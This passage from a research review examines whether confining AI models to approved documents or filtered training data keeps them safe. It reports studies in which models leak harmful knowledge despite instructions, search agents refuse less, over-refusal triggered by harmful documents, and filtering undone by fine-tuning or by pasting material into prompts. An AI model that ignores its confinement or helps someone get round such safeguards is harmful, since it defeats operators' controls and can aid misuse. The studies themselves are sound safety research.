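Researchers at Albany Medical College then tried the treatment. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes how they randomly assigned 32 patients to twelve fish oil capsules a day or an olive oil placebo. In a letter to an information science journal, Swanson quoted their conclusion that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure" and delay the tightening of the blood vessels. He counted this as support for his method. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small. The researchers also gave a different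 reason for expecting a benefit, which concerned how blood vessels respond to a poor blood supply, so they tested Swanson's conclusion more than his reasoning about thick blood.

Swanson also found overlooked evidence linking magnesium to migraine, according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*. In 2001, he and his colleagues applied the method to biodefence, using published work on viruses.

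### How many of the leads are false?

The method looks for two topics, A and C, that no article links to each other, where one set of articles links A to a third topic, B, and another set links C to B. But almost any two topics are connected through some third topic. If a disease has 100 linking terms and each leads to 100 further topics, there are up to 10,000 candidates, and most will be useless.

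*Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* measured this on article records from before 1986. Raynaud's appeared alongside 1,852 other terms, of which at most 8% were useful links. Fish oil came 141st or 128th among the candidates, depending on the ranking rule. The researchers then trained a program to discard unpromising links and kept only certain types of concept. That left 47 linking terms and raised fish oil to 80th or 45th.

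Simpler rankings did worse. When *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked candidates by how many linking terms they shared with the disease, fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium 166th for migraine. With a standard statistical score, they ranked 1,512th and 458th.

The researchers who produced those rankings did not consider them a fair test of Swanson, because they thought he had not started from a disease and searched through everything that might be linked to it. *EpiphaNet*, however, describes the Raynaud's search as starting from the disease. If Swanson already suspected a link with fish oil, he had used his own judgement to rule out most other candidates before he began.

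None of these figures is a hit rate. Measuring one would require testing the candidates ranked above fish oil, some of which might also be good treatments. Developers have often tested their systems on Swanson's own successes instead. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature*, for example, validates its system on Raynaud's and fish oil, migraine and magnesium, and Alzheimer's disease and the drug indomethacin. A system can pass that test and still produce hundreds of bad suggestions for every good one.

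So an assistant confined to the medical literature of 1985 could have suggested fish oil for Raynaud's, but it would have taken a trial to find out whether that suggestion was any better than the others on its list.

### What computation adds

By the measure of information used so far, Swanson added nothing. Write C for the corpus and f(C) for anything that a system computes from it. Someone who has C can compute f(C) too, so

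H(f(C) | C) = 0,

and for any secret S,

I(S; f(C)) ≤ I(S; C).

By the data processing inequality, no summary, comparison or chain of reasoning drawn from a corpus alone can carry more information about a subject than the corpus itself. This leaves open how a computation can teach anyone anything.

Recombining known material can produce new knowledge, as factoring 2021 shows. The only two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 2021 are 43 and 47, so in Shannon's sense anyone who knows the number 2021 has no uncertainty about its factors. Yet most people who see the number do not know them. They could find them by trying the prime numbers in order, with thirteen failures before 43, or more quickly by noticing that 2021 is 2025 − 4, or 45² − 2², which equals (45 − 2) × (45 + 2). Anyone who is told the factors can check them with a single multiplication.

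Shannon's theory ignores all this work because it assumes a reader who instantly sees every consequence of what they have read, whereas real readers have limited time. Factoring a 617-digit number, a common size in encryption, by trying primes in order could take more than 10^300 divisions. Faster methods exist, but much of online security has long relied on the assumption that no ordinary computer can find the factors in a reasonable time.

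Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define information for a reader with limited time. They consider every program P that runs within a time limit and assigns probabilities to the possible values of some data X. From these they pick the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data for a reader who has the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is called epiplexity, which is the structure that such a reader can learn, and the second is called time-bounded entropy, which is whatever still looks random to that reader.

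The difference from Shannon's measure is greatest for a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. If a 256-bit seed produces a million-bit string, the string's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines all of it. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for a reader with realistic computing power, the time-bounded entropy is close to the full length of the string. The epiplexity stays close to a small constant, because such a reader can find no pattern to learn. The theorem describes what happens as seeds get longer, so these numbers are only an illustration.

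They also discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games better than any human by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The rules are short and fixed, so Shannon's theory seems to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

The new measure, epiplexity, applies to data drawn at random, not to the number 2021 itself, because a very short program could store its factors, 43 and 47. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity doesn't indicate whether the structure it measures is useful for a given task, so an operator can't use it to judge whether what a system works out from a corpus is dangerous.

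Combining approved items therefore adds nothing for a reader with unlimited time, but it can add a great deal for everyone else. The museum guide's guarantee still holds, however much computing the system does. But if the corpus does determine the secret, only the difficulty of the calculation protects it, and that depends on the reader's methods and machines. If a reviewer can't see how to get from the documents to the secret, that may be little evidence that the assistant can't.

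### Theorems from a page of axioms

Fish oil might have failed its trial even if every article Swanson relied on was correct, whereas a mathematical conclusion that follows from its premises must be true if they are. Most modern mathematics rests on about ten axioms, which fit on one page, though some are templates for infinitely many statements. A theorem is whatever follows from these axioms by fixed rules. A simple program could in principle list all possible proofs in order of length and print the theorem each one proves, so a corpus containing only the axioms and the rules determines every theorem anyone will ever prove from them.

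That program would be useless in practice. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^1,699 strings of a thousand characters, and many proofs are far longer.

In 2026 AI systems found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), singles out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as solving a large class of problems with no known fast method. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026).

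The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). OpenAI had proved a weaker result about the same problem in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the formal statement of this weaker result takes nine lines and its proof takes 199 pages. Shannon's theory does not measure what the proof adds to the statement.

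Even these systems reached only some of what follows from the axioms. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and reported results on roughly 9% of them. According to Leech and colleagues, 63% of those results were full solutions. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days.

These systems were all general-purpose models that had learned from a huge body of text, including mathematicians' published reasoning, and could work on a problem for hours. Their results show how much follows from known premises, but not what an assistant confined to fetching and summarising approved documents can do, or how well a model can infer facts that developers removed from its training data.

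Ideas are also easier to test in mathematics than in medicine. A computer can check a proof written in Lean without any experiment, so a system can try thousands of bad ideas to find a good one. Someone with a list of possible treatments for Raynaud's would need to run a trial for each.

### Answers that were already in print

AI systems have also settled supposedly open problems by finding the answer in the literature. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind problems in scattered sources. Thomas Bloom's website catalogues them and listed 685 of 1,105 as open at the end of October 2025. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) describe how two of them gave OpenAI's GPT-5 each open problem and told it to search the internet for a solution.

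GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems and notable partial progress on ten more. One solution was a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. Another followed from a more general theorem in a paper that mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem. An ordinary search would probably have missed that paper, because it used different vocabulary for the same ideas.

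In one of the cases of partial progress, GPT-5 had to add a step of its own. Erdős had asked for a certain kind of network of points and links in which any m points include nearly m/2 with no links between them. The paper GPT-5 found proved something slightly different, that nearly all of any m points can be split into two groups with no links inside either group. GPT-5 pointed out that the larger group must contain at least half of those points, which gives the nearly m/2 that Erdős had asked for. The deduction is easy, but apparently nobody had connected that paper with the problem.

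A later project found the same mixture of old and new answers. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the project used AI to screen 700 of the Erdős problems listed as open, and experts then judged the results. They counted 13 problems as addressed, eight with solutions already in the literature and five with solutions that seemed to be new.

### Is it only shallow recombination?

Some critics think that language models never do much more than retrieve text that roughly resembles what the question calls for and adjust it to fit. To them, an answer that looks new is either an old result without its source or a small variation on one. The nickname "stochastic parrots", which dates from 2021, expresses the same idea, though Aaronson used it ironically in his headline about the Riemann hypothesis.

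Bubeck and colleagues report a case that fits this view well. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it produced an elegant proof of half the answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. They then learned that another mathematician, Alon, had published the whole result nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had given exactly the same proof as Alon without mentioning him.

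Bloom's experience with the Erdős problems also partly supports the critics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which he co-wrote, says that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward changes to well-known techniques. It names three clear exceptions. In November 2025 the mathematician Timothy Gowers, one of Bubeck's co-authors, still thought a language model was unlikely to come up with the main idea for solving a difficult problem.

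However, retrieval can't explain everything GPT-5 did. Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, gave it the first version of a paper too recent to be in its training data. The paper was about gradient descent, a method of finding the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. It proved that progress follows a smooth pattern for steps up to a certain size. GPT-5 raised that limit to 1.5 times the size, and Bubeck confirmed that it had not searched the web. A second version of the paper, which GPT-5 did not have, raised the limit to 1.75 times and showed that this was the best possible, but its proof was quite different from GPT-5's. GPT-5's proof was a single modest result, which Bubeck thought most experts could have reached in a few days, but there was no existing proof of it to retrieve.

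The results of October 2026 are much harder to dismiss as shallow. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found OpenAI's proof horribly written, but she also said, in messages that Aaronson published, that it "invents a completely new bizarre code".

Other proofs used familiar methods. The mathematician Roman Sauer thought two problems "could not be farther apart", but in OpenAI's solutions to both he found a trick he had often used himself. He calls both solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). According to Leech and colleagues, the October paper on the Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. They still call the result "unprecedented", and it was stronger than anything mathematicians had achieved in more than a century.

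The critics are therefore often right that the ingredients are already known, but the results aren't necessarily minor. Sauer mentions a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they use again and again. A proof that uses only old tricks can still settle a question that nobody could answer before.

For someone confining an AI, originality matters less than whether a harmful conclusion follows from the approved documents. Swanson's chain had only two steps, about the fewest that recombination can involve, yet a reviewer approving one article at a time would have missed it. If an assistant could manage only two steps, reviewers could use software to search the corpus for short chains before approving it, though they would have to sort through many false leads. If it can manage hundreds of steps, as the best models now can in mathematics, reviewers would need a system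 at least as capable to find what it might infer.

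## Do language models stay safe when told to answer only from approved documents?

The simplest way to confine a RAG system is restriction by instruction, which means telling it in the prompt to use only the supplied documents. The language model can still write anything, and whether it keeps to the documents depends on its training. Restriction by construction means building a system that cannot output anything from outside the documents, such as a selection-only system. Most experiments concern restriction by instruction. Researchers ask a model harmful questions with and without documents, then compare the answers.

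### Safe documents, unsafe answers

An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their corpus was English Wikipedia, cut into about 20 million paragraphs. Each model answered under three conditions:

1. It had no documents and relied on its own knowledge.
2. It had the five paragraphs that best matched the question in a keyword search, with an instruction to use only those.
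3. It had the same five paragraphs, with an instruction to use its own knowledge as well.

Another language model, Llama Guard 2, then labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

Most of the models gave far more unsafe answers with documents than without. For Llama-3-8B, a small model that refused almost everything on its own, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, or from about 17 answers to about 514. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share barely changed, from 0.3% to about 1%. Models told to use only the documents gave unsafe answers at nearly the same rate as models invited to add what they knew.

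Wikipedia contains some dangerous material, but it accounted for only a minority of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers. An and colleagues had two models check the paragraphs and counted a set of five as unsafe if both models flagged any one of them. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. When Llama-3-8B received one of those, 31.5% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 7.9% when it received a safe set. Harmful documents made unsafe answers more likely, but they were so rare that 81.8% of the unsafe answers came from safe sets. A perfect document filter would have lowered the model's overall rate of unsafe answers only from 9.2% to about 7.9%.

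An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that came from safe documents and found two causes, though they didn't count how often each occurred. In some answers, the model used harmless facts for a harmful purpose. For example, one document explained why some people deny climate change and how to reply to them, and the model used it to write a misleading speech in favour of denial. The model added a purpose that the document didn't have, which contradicts the fourth premise of the argument for safety, that choosing, ordering and combining approved items add nothing.

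In other answers, the model supplied harmful details from its own knowledge, despite the instruction. This contradicts the second premise, that the outputs contain nothing from outside the corpus. Yet the same model often withheld those details when it had no documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, doesn't carry over well to summarising sources. Even one document could change a model's behaviour, and more documents generally made unsafe answers more likely.

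An and colleagues also measured how well the models obeyed the instruction on 445 harmless questions. With relevant paragraphs, most models answered about two thirds or more correctly. The researchers then swapped in random paragraphs, so that a fully obedient model would score zero. Phi-3-Medium still got 28.8% right and Llama-2-70B 21.1%, while GPT-4o got 2.9%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.9% and Llama-3-8B only 0.3%. Llama-3-8B kept to the documents almost perfectly in this test, yet it produced hundreds of unsafe answers in the main experiment. A test on harmless questions is therefore a poor predictor of how well the restriction will hold on harmful ones.

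A low unsafe rate can also be misleading. Gemma-7B's safety seemed unaffected by documents, but this was partly because it read them poorly. It answered only 42.5% of the harmless questions correctly and refused 22.2%, often because it wrongly concluded that the paragraphs didn't contain the answer.

Giving a model documents did make one kind of attack harder. Attackers can add a specially computed string of text to a harmful question to get a model to answer it. An and colleagues computed such strings for Llama-3-8B without documents, and the strings mostly failed once the model had documents. Strings computed with the documents in place worked better.

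### Taking the answer out of the documents

An and colleagues used whatever paragraphs the search found, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a harmful fact from that of a harmful topic. Indira Saravanan and Fraser chose the documents themselves. They had a Claude model look through Wikipedia articles for information someone could misuse and write questions those articles would answer. They then tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 346 of the questions.

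Each model answered every question in four conditions: with no documents, with an article containing the answer, with articles on the same topic that didn't contain it, and with random articles on harmless subjects. Whenever there were documents, the prompt told the model to use only those. This table shows the percentage of answers that gave the specific harmful information the question asked for:

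| Model | No documents | Answer in the documents | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

The last two columns are good evidence for confinement. When the documents covered the topic but didn't contain the answer, three of the five models gave the answer less often than they did with no documents. Gemma's rate fell by two thirds. Phi's and Qwen's rates rose, but only by about eight and five answers out of 346, in a single run, which could easily be chance. With random documents, all five models' rates were close to zero. The models knew some of the answers, since they gave them without documents, and the instruction mostly stopped them from using that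 knowledge.

With random documents, the models increasingly refused by saying that the documents lacked the information, and less often because the request was dangerous. Indira Saravanan and Fraser don't count this as true safety, because they think a safe model should be unwilling to give dangerous advice. This kind of refusal disappears as soon as someone adds the missing document, though it might satisfy an operator who relies on confinement and expects the system to stop when its corpus has no answer.

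The second column shows that all five models then gave the harmful answer far more often, at rates from 41% to 91%. The first premise, that reviewers correctly judged every item harmless, fails in this case. The Claude model wrote 987 harmful questions that Wikipedia articles could answer, though many people would approve Wikipedia as a corpus without hesitation. Telling a model to rely on the documents does not protect against a harmful passage that reviewers missed.

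Harmful documents can also make a system less useful by leading it to refuse harmless questions. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmless questions, mostly with some harmful text among the documents, and the model refused 53.4% of the questions. Entirely harmless document sets had little effect on refusals, so reviewing a corpus carefully also helps honest users.

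### Why the two studies differ

Indira Saravanan and Fraser found less evidence than An and colleagues that safe documents cause unsafe answers. One likely reason is that the two teams asked different questions. An and colleagues included misinformation, political campaigning, and legal and financial advice, and a model can easily turn a harmless article into propaganda or advice. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out specialised advice and requests to write harmful content. Their accuracy score checks for one particular fact, so it measures leaks from the model's own knowledge fairly well but would miss most cases where a model puts harmless facts to a harmful use.

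It would also miss a dangerous answer that differed from the one in the article. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three automated judges rate the answers for harm, and counted an answer as unsafe if at least two judges rated it so. By that measure, Qwen was clearly more harmful with on-topic documents than with none. In one case, its answer stated that the documents didn't contain the information, then gave a method anyway. With random documents, its answer to the same question stopped after that statement.

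The judges are a weak point of both studies. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's study, two of the three judges agreed with each other at 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, but the third agreed with them at only 0.47 and 0.48. On questions about cyberattacks, one judge flagged 24% of the answers and another flagged 4.2%. An and colleagues used a single judge for the answers, so their exact percentages depend on that judge's standard for harm. Some of the answers it could flag are mild, and An and colleagues acknowledge that answering a legal question may be proper for an assistant whose corpus is a set of statutes.

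Both studies are also limited by the models they tested. Most of the models An and colleagues tested were small, and all are old by the standards of late 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser didn't test commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Both studies scored each answer separately, so they can't detect answers that are harmful only in combination.

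### Systems that do their own searching

A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, reads the results and may search again before answering. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, found that five models generally refused fewer harmful requests once they could search Wikipedia or the web. Adding safety reminders to the prompt usually recovered only part of the loss. On one test, Llama 3.2 refused 82% of requests without search, 65% with Wikipedia, and 75% with Wikipedia and the reminders. On another, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 96% to 85% with Wikipedia and then to 76% with the reminders, though the second drop may be due to chance.

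In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) tested agents that searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018. Without documents, Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 14.3% of 313 harmful requests. The figure was 27.3% when it worked as a search agent and 51.0% when it had to read documents every time. Training the search agent to answer ordinary questions more accurately raised its rate of harmful answers from 27.3% to 36.3%.

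Removing unsafe documents from that trained agent's search results lowered its rate of harmful answers only to 35.2%, and blocking unsafe searches lowered it to 31.1%. But when Zhan and colleagues also rewarded the agent during training for safe queries and safe, helpful answers, the rate fell to 0.2%, and the agent answered just as many trivia questions correctly. It then searched on only 4.9% of the harmful requests, down from 68.6%. The method worked less well on a smaller model, which still gave harmful answers to 15.0% of the requests. These results suggest that how developers train the model matters much more than rechecking a corpus that is already mostly harmless.

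Even a document that warns against something can make a model more likely to help with it. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave agents real web pages, asked them to base their responses to harmful requests on those pages, and rated the responses from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Eight open models averaged 1.80 with no page and 1.72 with pages on unrelated topics. The average rose to 2.25 with pages that opposed the harmful behaviour, such as safety warnings, and to 2.91 with pages that directly enabled it.

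Nawal and colleagues often found that the harmful details in the models' answers were not on the page. When they hid the words specific to the harmful subject, the models refused again. The researchers think a relevant page activates what the model already knows about the topic, even if the page argues against the behaviour. This severely tests the second premise, since a safety warning is the sort of document a reviewer would approve. However, the prompts didn't forbid outside knowledge, so the results show how easily models use it but don't measure how often they break an explicit rule.

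The effect was much smaller in some commercial models. Warning pages raised the average by 0.07 for Claude Sonnet and o4-mini and 0.09 for GPT-4, and those models refused most such requests. The increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.61. Good safety training seems to prevent most of the damage, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in An and colleagues' experiment, but it works by making the model refuse rather than by limiting its answers to the documents.

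### Do stronger models keep to their sources?

Accuracy tests give some idea of how well stronger models stay within a supplied document. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) checked whether the document fully supported each model's long answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of 15 models, at 74.2%, while GPT-5 scored 69.6% and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%. A model that knows more does not necessarily stay within a document better. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro at recalling facts from memory (76.4% against 63.2%) but slightly lower at staying within the document (69.0%).

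Asking a model to quote its sources doesn't ensure that they support its claims. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang and Chen (2026) asked models to answer clinical questions and back each claim with a word-for-word quote from reference material. Claude Opus 5 attached such quotes to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. Each of the remaining claims contained at least some detail that its quote didn't support, and a reader who saw a genuine quotation beside it might not notice. Those claims weren't necessarily false or dangerous.

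A correct answer also doesn't prove that a system found it in the documents. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) shows that training can already give models the facts they need to answer questions in tests of search agents. An agent may then search only to confirm those facts. An operator who checks a confined assistant with ordinary questions could likewise mistake an answer from memory for one from the corpus, because the two may look identical.

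One response is to train the model to remember fewer facts. For *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text in which software had replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities with placeholders. The models could barely recall facts about named things, but they were better at using text they were given. With passages retrieved from Wikipedia, a model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 44.9% of one set of questions correctly, compared with 35.7% for an otherwise identical model trained on the original text. It also declined to answer more often (19% compared with 11%).

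This makes it easier for a model to follow an instruction to answer only from approved documents, but doesn't guarantee that it will. The software missed about 13% of names. More importantly for safety, a dangerous procedure may contain no names at all, in which case the model could learn it as usual. Cohen and colleagues tested accuracy and didn't ask harmful questions.

### Systems that can only copy

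A system restricted by construction does not let the language model write the answer. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for about 114,000 research papers on language technology. The system first retrieves excerpts that match the question. A small model with 150 million parameters then labels each word or piece of a word as relevant or not, and the program copies out the relevant stretches. The model cannot add words of its own, whatever it learned in training.

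An operator could also have a large language model choose passages to quote and a simple program discard any that don't appear in the source. Zhang and Chen's models produced real quotations too, but nothing ensured that the surrounding sentences matched the source.

If an approved article on a dangerous topic leaves out the crucial step, a system that only copies text can't fill it in from memory in its own words the way Qwen did. But outside knowledge can still affect what any such system selects. Recski and colleagues trained their small model on examples that a much larger one, Qwen 3.6, had labelled, so the larger model's labels influenced which text the smaller one selected as relevant.

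A system that can only copy text is less useful, because it can't summarise a long report, explain a term in simpler language or reconcile two guidelines. Choosing which words to copy is also hard. Recski and colleagues compared their system's selections with those of human researchers, using a score that penalises both missed and unnecessary words. Their system scored 53.6 out of 100, and the best large language model they tried scored 48.7. The test was small, with 20 questions and 100 excerpts, and the researchers themselves found it hard to decide which words counted as an answer.

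Copying also leaves the fourth premise open. Such a system could quote the deniers' arguments from the article on climate change denial and leave out the replies. The problem is worse if the system can start and stop a quotation anywhere. An 800-word excerpt contains about 320,000 runs of consecutive words, so the choice of run can carry about 18 bits of information, in addition to what the choice of excerpt carries. Recski and colleagues' program drops stretches shorter than ten characters, but this does not prevent misleading cuts. If a leaflet says "Never take this tablet with alcohol", then "take this tablet with alcohol" is a word-for-word quotation from it. An operator can prevent such cuts by returning only whole paragraphs, which reviewers have read in the form the user will see.

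## Does leaving dangerous material out of training data limit a model?

If a system has to write freely and not just copy text, its developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the language model by removing dangerous material from the training data. This appeals most to developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. With a little further training, known as fine-tuning, users can stop such a model from refusing dangerous requests. But if the model never learned how to do something dangerous, it won't be much help with it even when it doesn't refuse.

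### Training without the hazardous pages

Few researchers outside the big companies can afford to test this, because it means training whole models from scratch. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did so for biology that someone could misuse. They filtered the training text in two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms passed without further review, as about 92% did.
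2. A classifier, a small model trained to sort documents into hazardous and harmless, judged the rest.

The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word list caught, 8.4% of the total. Most of those documents were probably harmless, since the classifier on a lenient setting removed only 0.9%. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

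O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered text and one on everything. They tested them on multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. The public version of this test is easy to beat without knowing any biology, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. So they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they measured how probable the model found each answer without showing it the alternatives. The strictest filter had these effects:

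| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard questions, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazard questions, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

With the options hidden, the filtered model did no better on the hazard questions than the 25% expected from guessing. Averaged over both versions, it beat guessing by 4.9 percentage points, compared with 14.7 for the unfiltered model, and it lost almost no general ability. The unfiltered model didn't know much either, though. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it scored 50% on the public test, and spent the rest of their computing budget on the filtering experiments. The questions also test factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to do harm.

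O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject. The filtered models improved but still scored well below the unfiltered one, whereas fine-tuning had usually broken earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid the circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores on the hazard questions.

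Ten thousand steps is still not many. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing. They also say this is enough to recover the lost performance, which goes further than O'Brien's account. O'Brien and colleagues expected good data to be harder to get than computing. The hazard test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and those documents are fairly harmless.

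Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a similar experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Accuracy on hazard questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing again scores 25%, so the model lost a third of its lead over guessing. They found no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, code or prose, but they didn't test whether fine-tuning could reverse the effect.

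The classifier that sorted sample documents best in Chen and colleagues' tests was a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they added it to their filter as a second check, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazard questions than a model trained with no filter. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the samples, which language models had written. A high score on sample documents therefore doesn't show that a filter works, so the developer has to train a model on the filtered data and test it.

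### Larger models

In experiments so far, filters that miss a few pages have worked better on larger models than on smaller ones, even though larger models need fewer examples to learn something.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual medical words and phrases from the training documents and kept the rest. For the largest model, this reduced performance on medical text as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000. Removing whole documents was equivalent to a factor of only about 30. Both methods had a bigger effect on larger models. With word-level filtering, the largest model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one filtered model wrongly described bone cysts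 as a type of bacteria.

Some researchers had worried that a model needs to know about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with word-level filtering learned this better than the unfiltered model. The model trained with whole documents filtered out refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

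Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the comparison to models with 5 billion parameters, removing subjects such as cybersecurity and nuclear physics from the training data. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models again widened with size. They speculate that a small model's skill in any subject is mostly general language skill, which it can learn from other text, while a larger model also learns details of the subject itself, which it can't do if the text containing them has been removed.

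These results depend on finding most of the hazardous material. In another experiment, Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data by subject, so the filter missed the hazardous text in the other half. The filtered model did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. Their alternative to filtering directs each subject into a part of the network that the developer can later switch off. With the same labels missing, this method lowered the figure to 60%.

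All these models are tiny by late 2026 standards, and Roland and colleagues say they haven't verified that the trend continues in the largest ones. Rathi and Radford think the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get past the filter.

Companies that train much larger models filter their data, but they publish little about it. OpenAI says it removed hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). In the same article, Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, calls the companies "incredibly secretive". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes removing sexual content and personal data but leaves filters for individual harms to future work. To measure how a filter affects a model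 of that size, someone would have to train a second model without the filter, at enormous expense.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering also seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a precise scientific fact appears in only a small share of documents, so removing them can remove the fact, but a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request, so no small set of documents is responsible for those behaviours.

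### Putting the missing page in the prompt

A user can supply in a prompt what a developer left out of the training data. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) made this point about unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model after training. Even if a developer removed every trace of a subject, a user could paste in a description of it and the model would behave as if it had known the subject all along. They called this "ununlearning" and concluded that developers would also have to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

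O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their filtered models. For each of 1,000 biology paper summaries, they had Claude write a question that was hard for a non-expert to answer alone but trivial with the summary. The filtered models did well once the summary was in the prompt, because the filter had removed facts about one subject but left their general knowledge of biology and their ability to read. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use the summary, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary.

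A person can have all the necessary information and still benefit from a capable system that puts it to use. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues argued in a footnote that a model would add little for someone who can paste the filtered material into a prompt, because that person already has it. O'Brien, the lead author, has since changed his mind. In an online post, he writes that he knows how to code and still gets "tremendous uplift" from a fleet of Claude agents that run his experiments (O'Brien, 2026). He now worries that the paper gave "a too rosy picture" and that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. He thinks filtering prevents a model from learning the material but can't protect an open-weight model by itself, because attackers can fine-tune the model or supply the material in a prompt.

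That seems a fair reading of his own experiments. Filtering measurably reduces what a model knows at release, and this effect lasts longer under fine-tuning than other safeguards do. But it doesn't limit what the model can do once somebody connects it to other sources. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) names online search tools as one such source. Search also tends to make models refuse fewer harmful requests.

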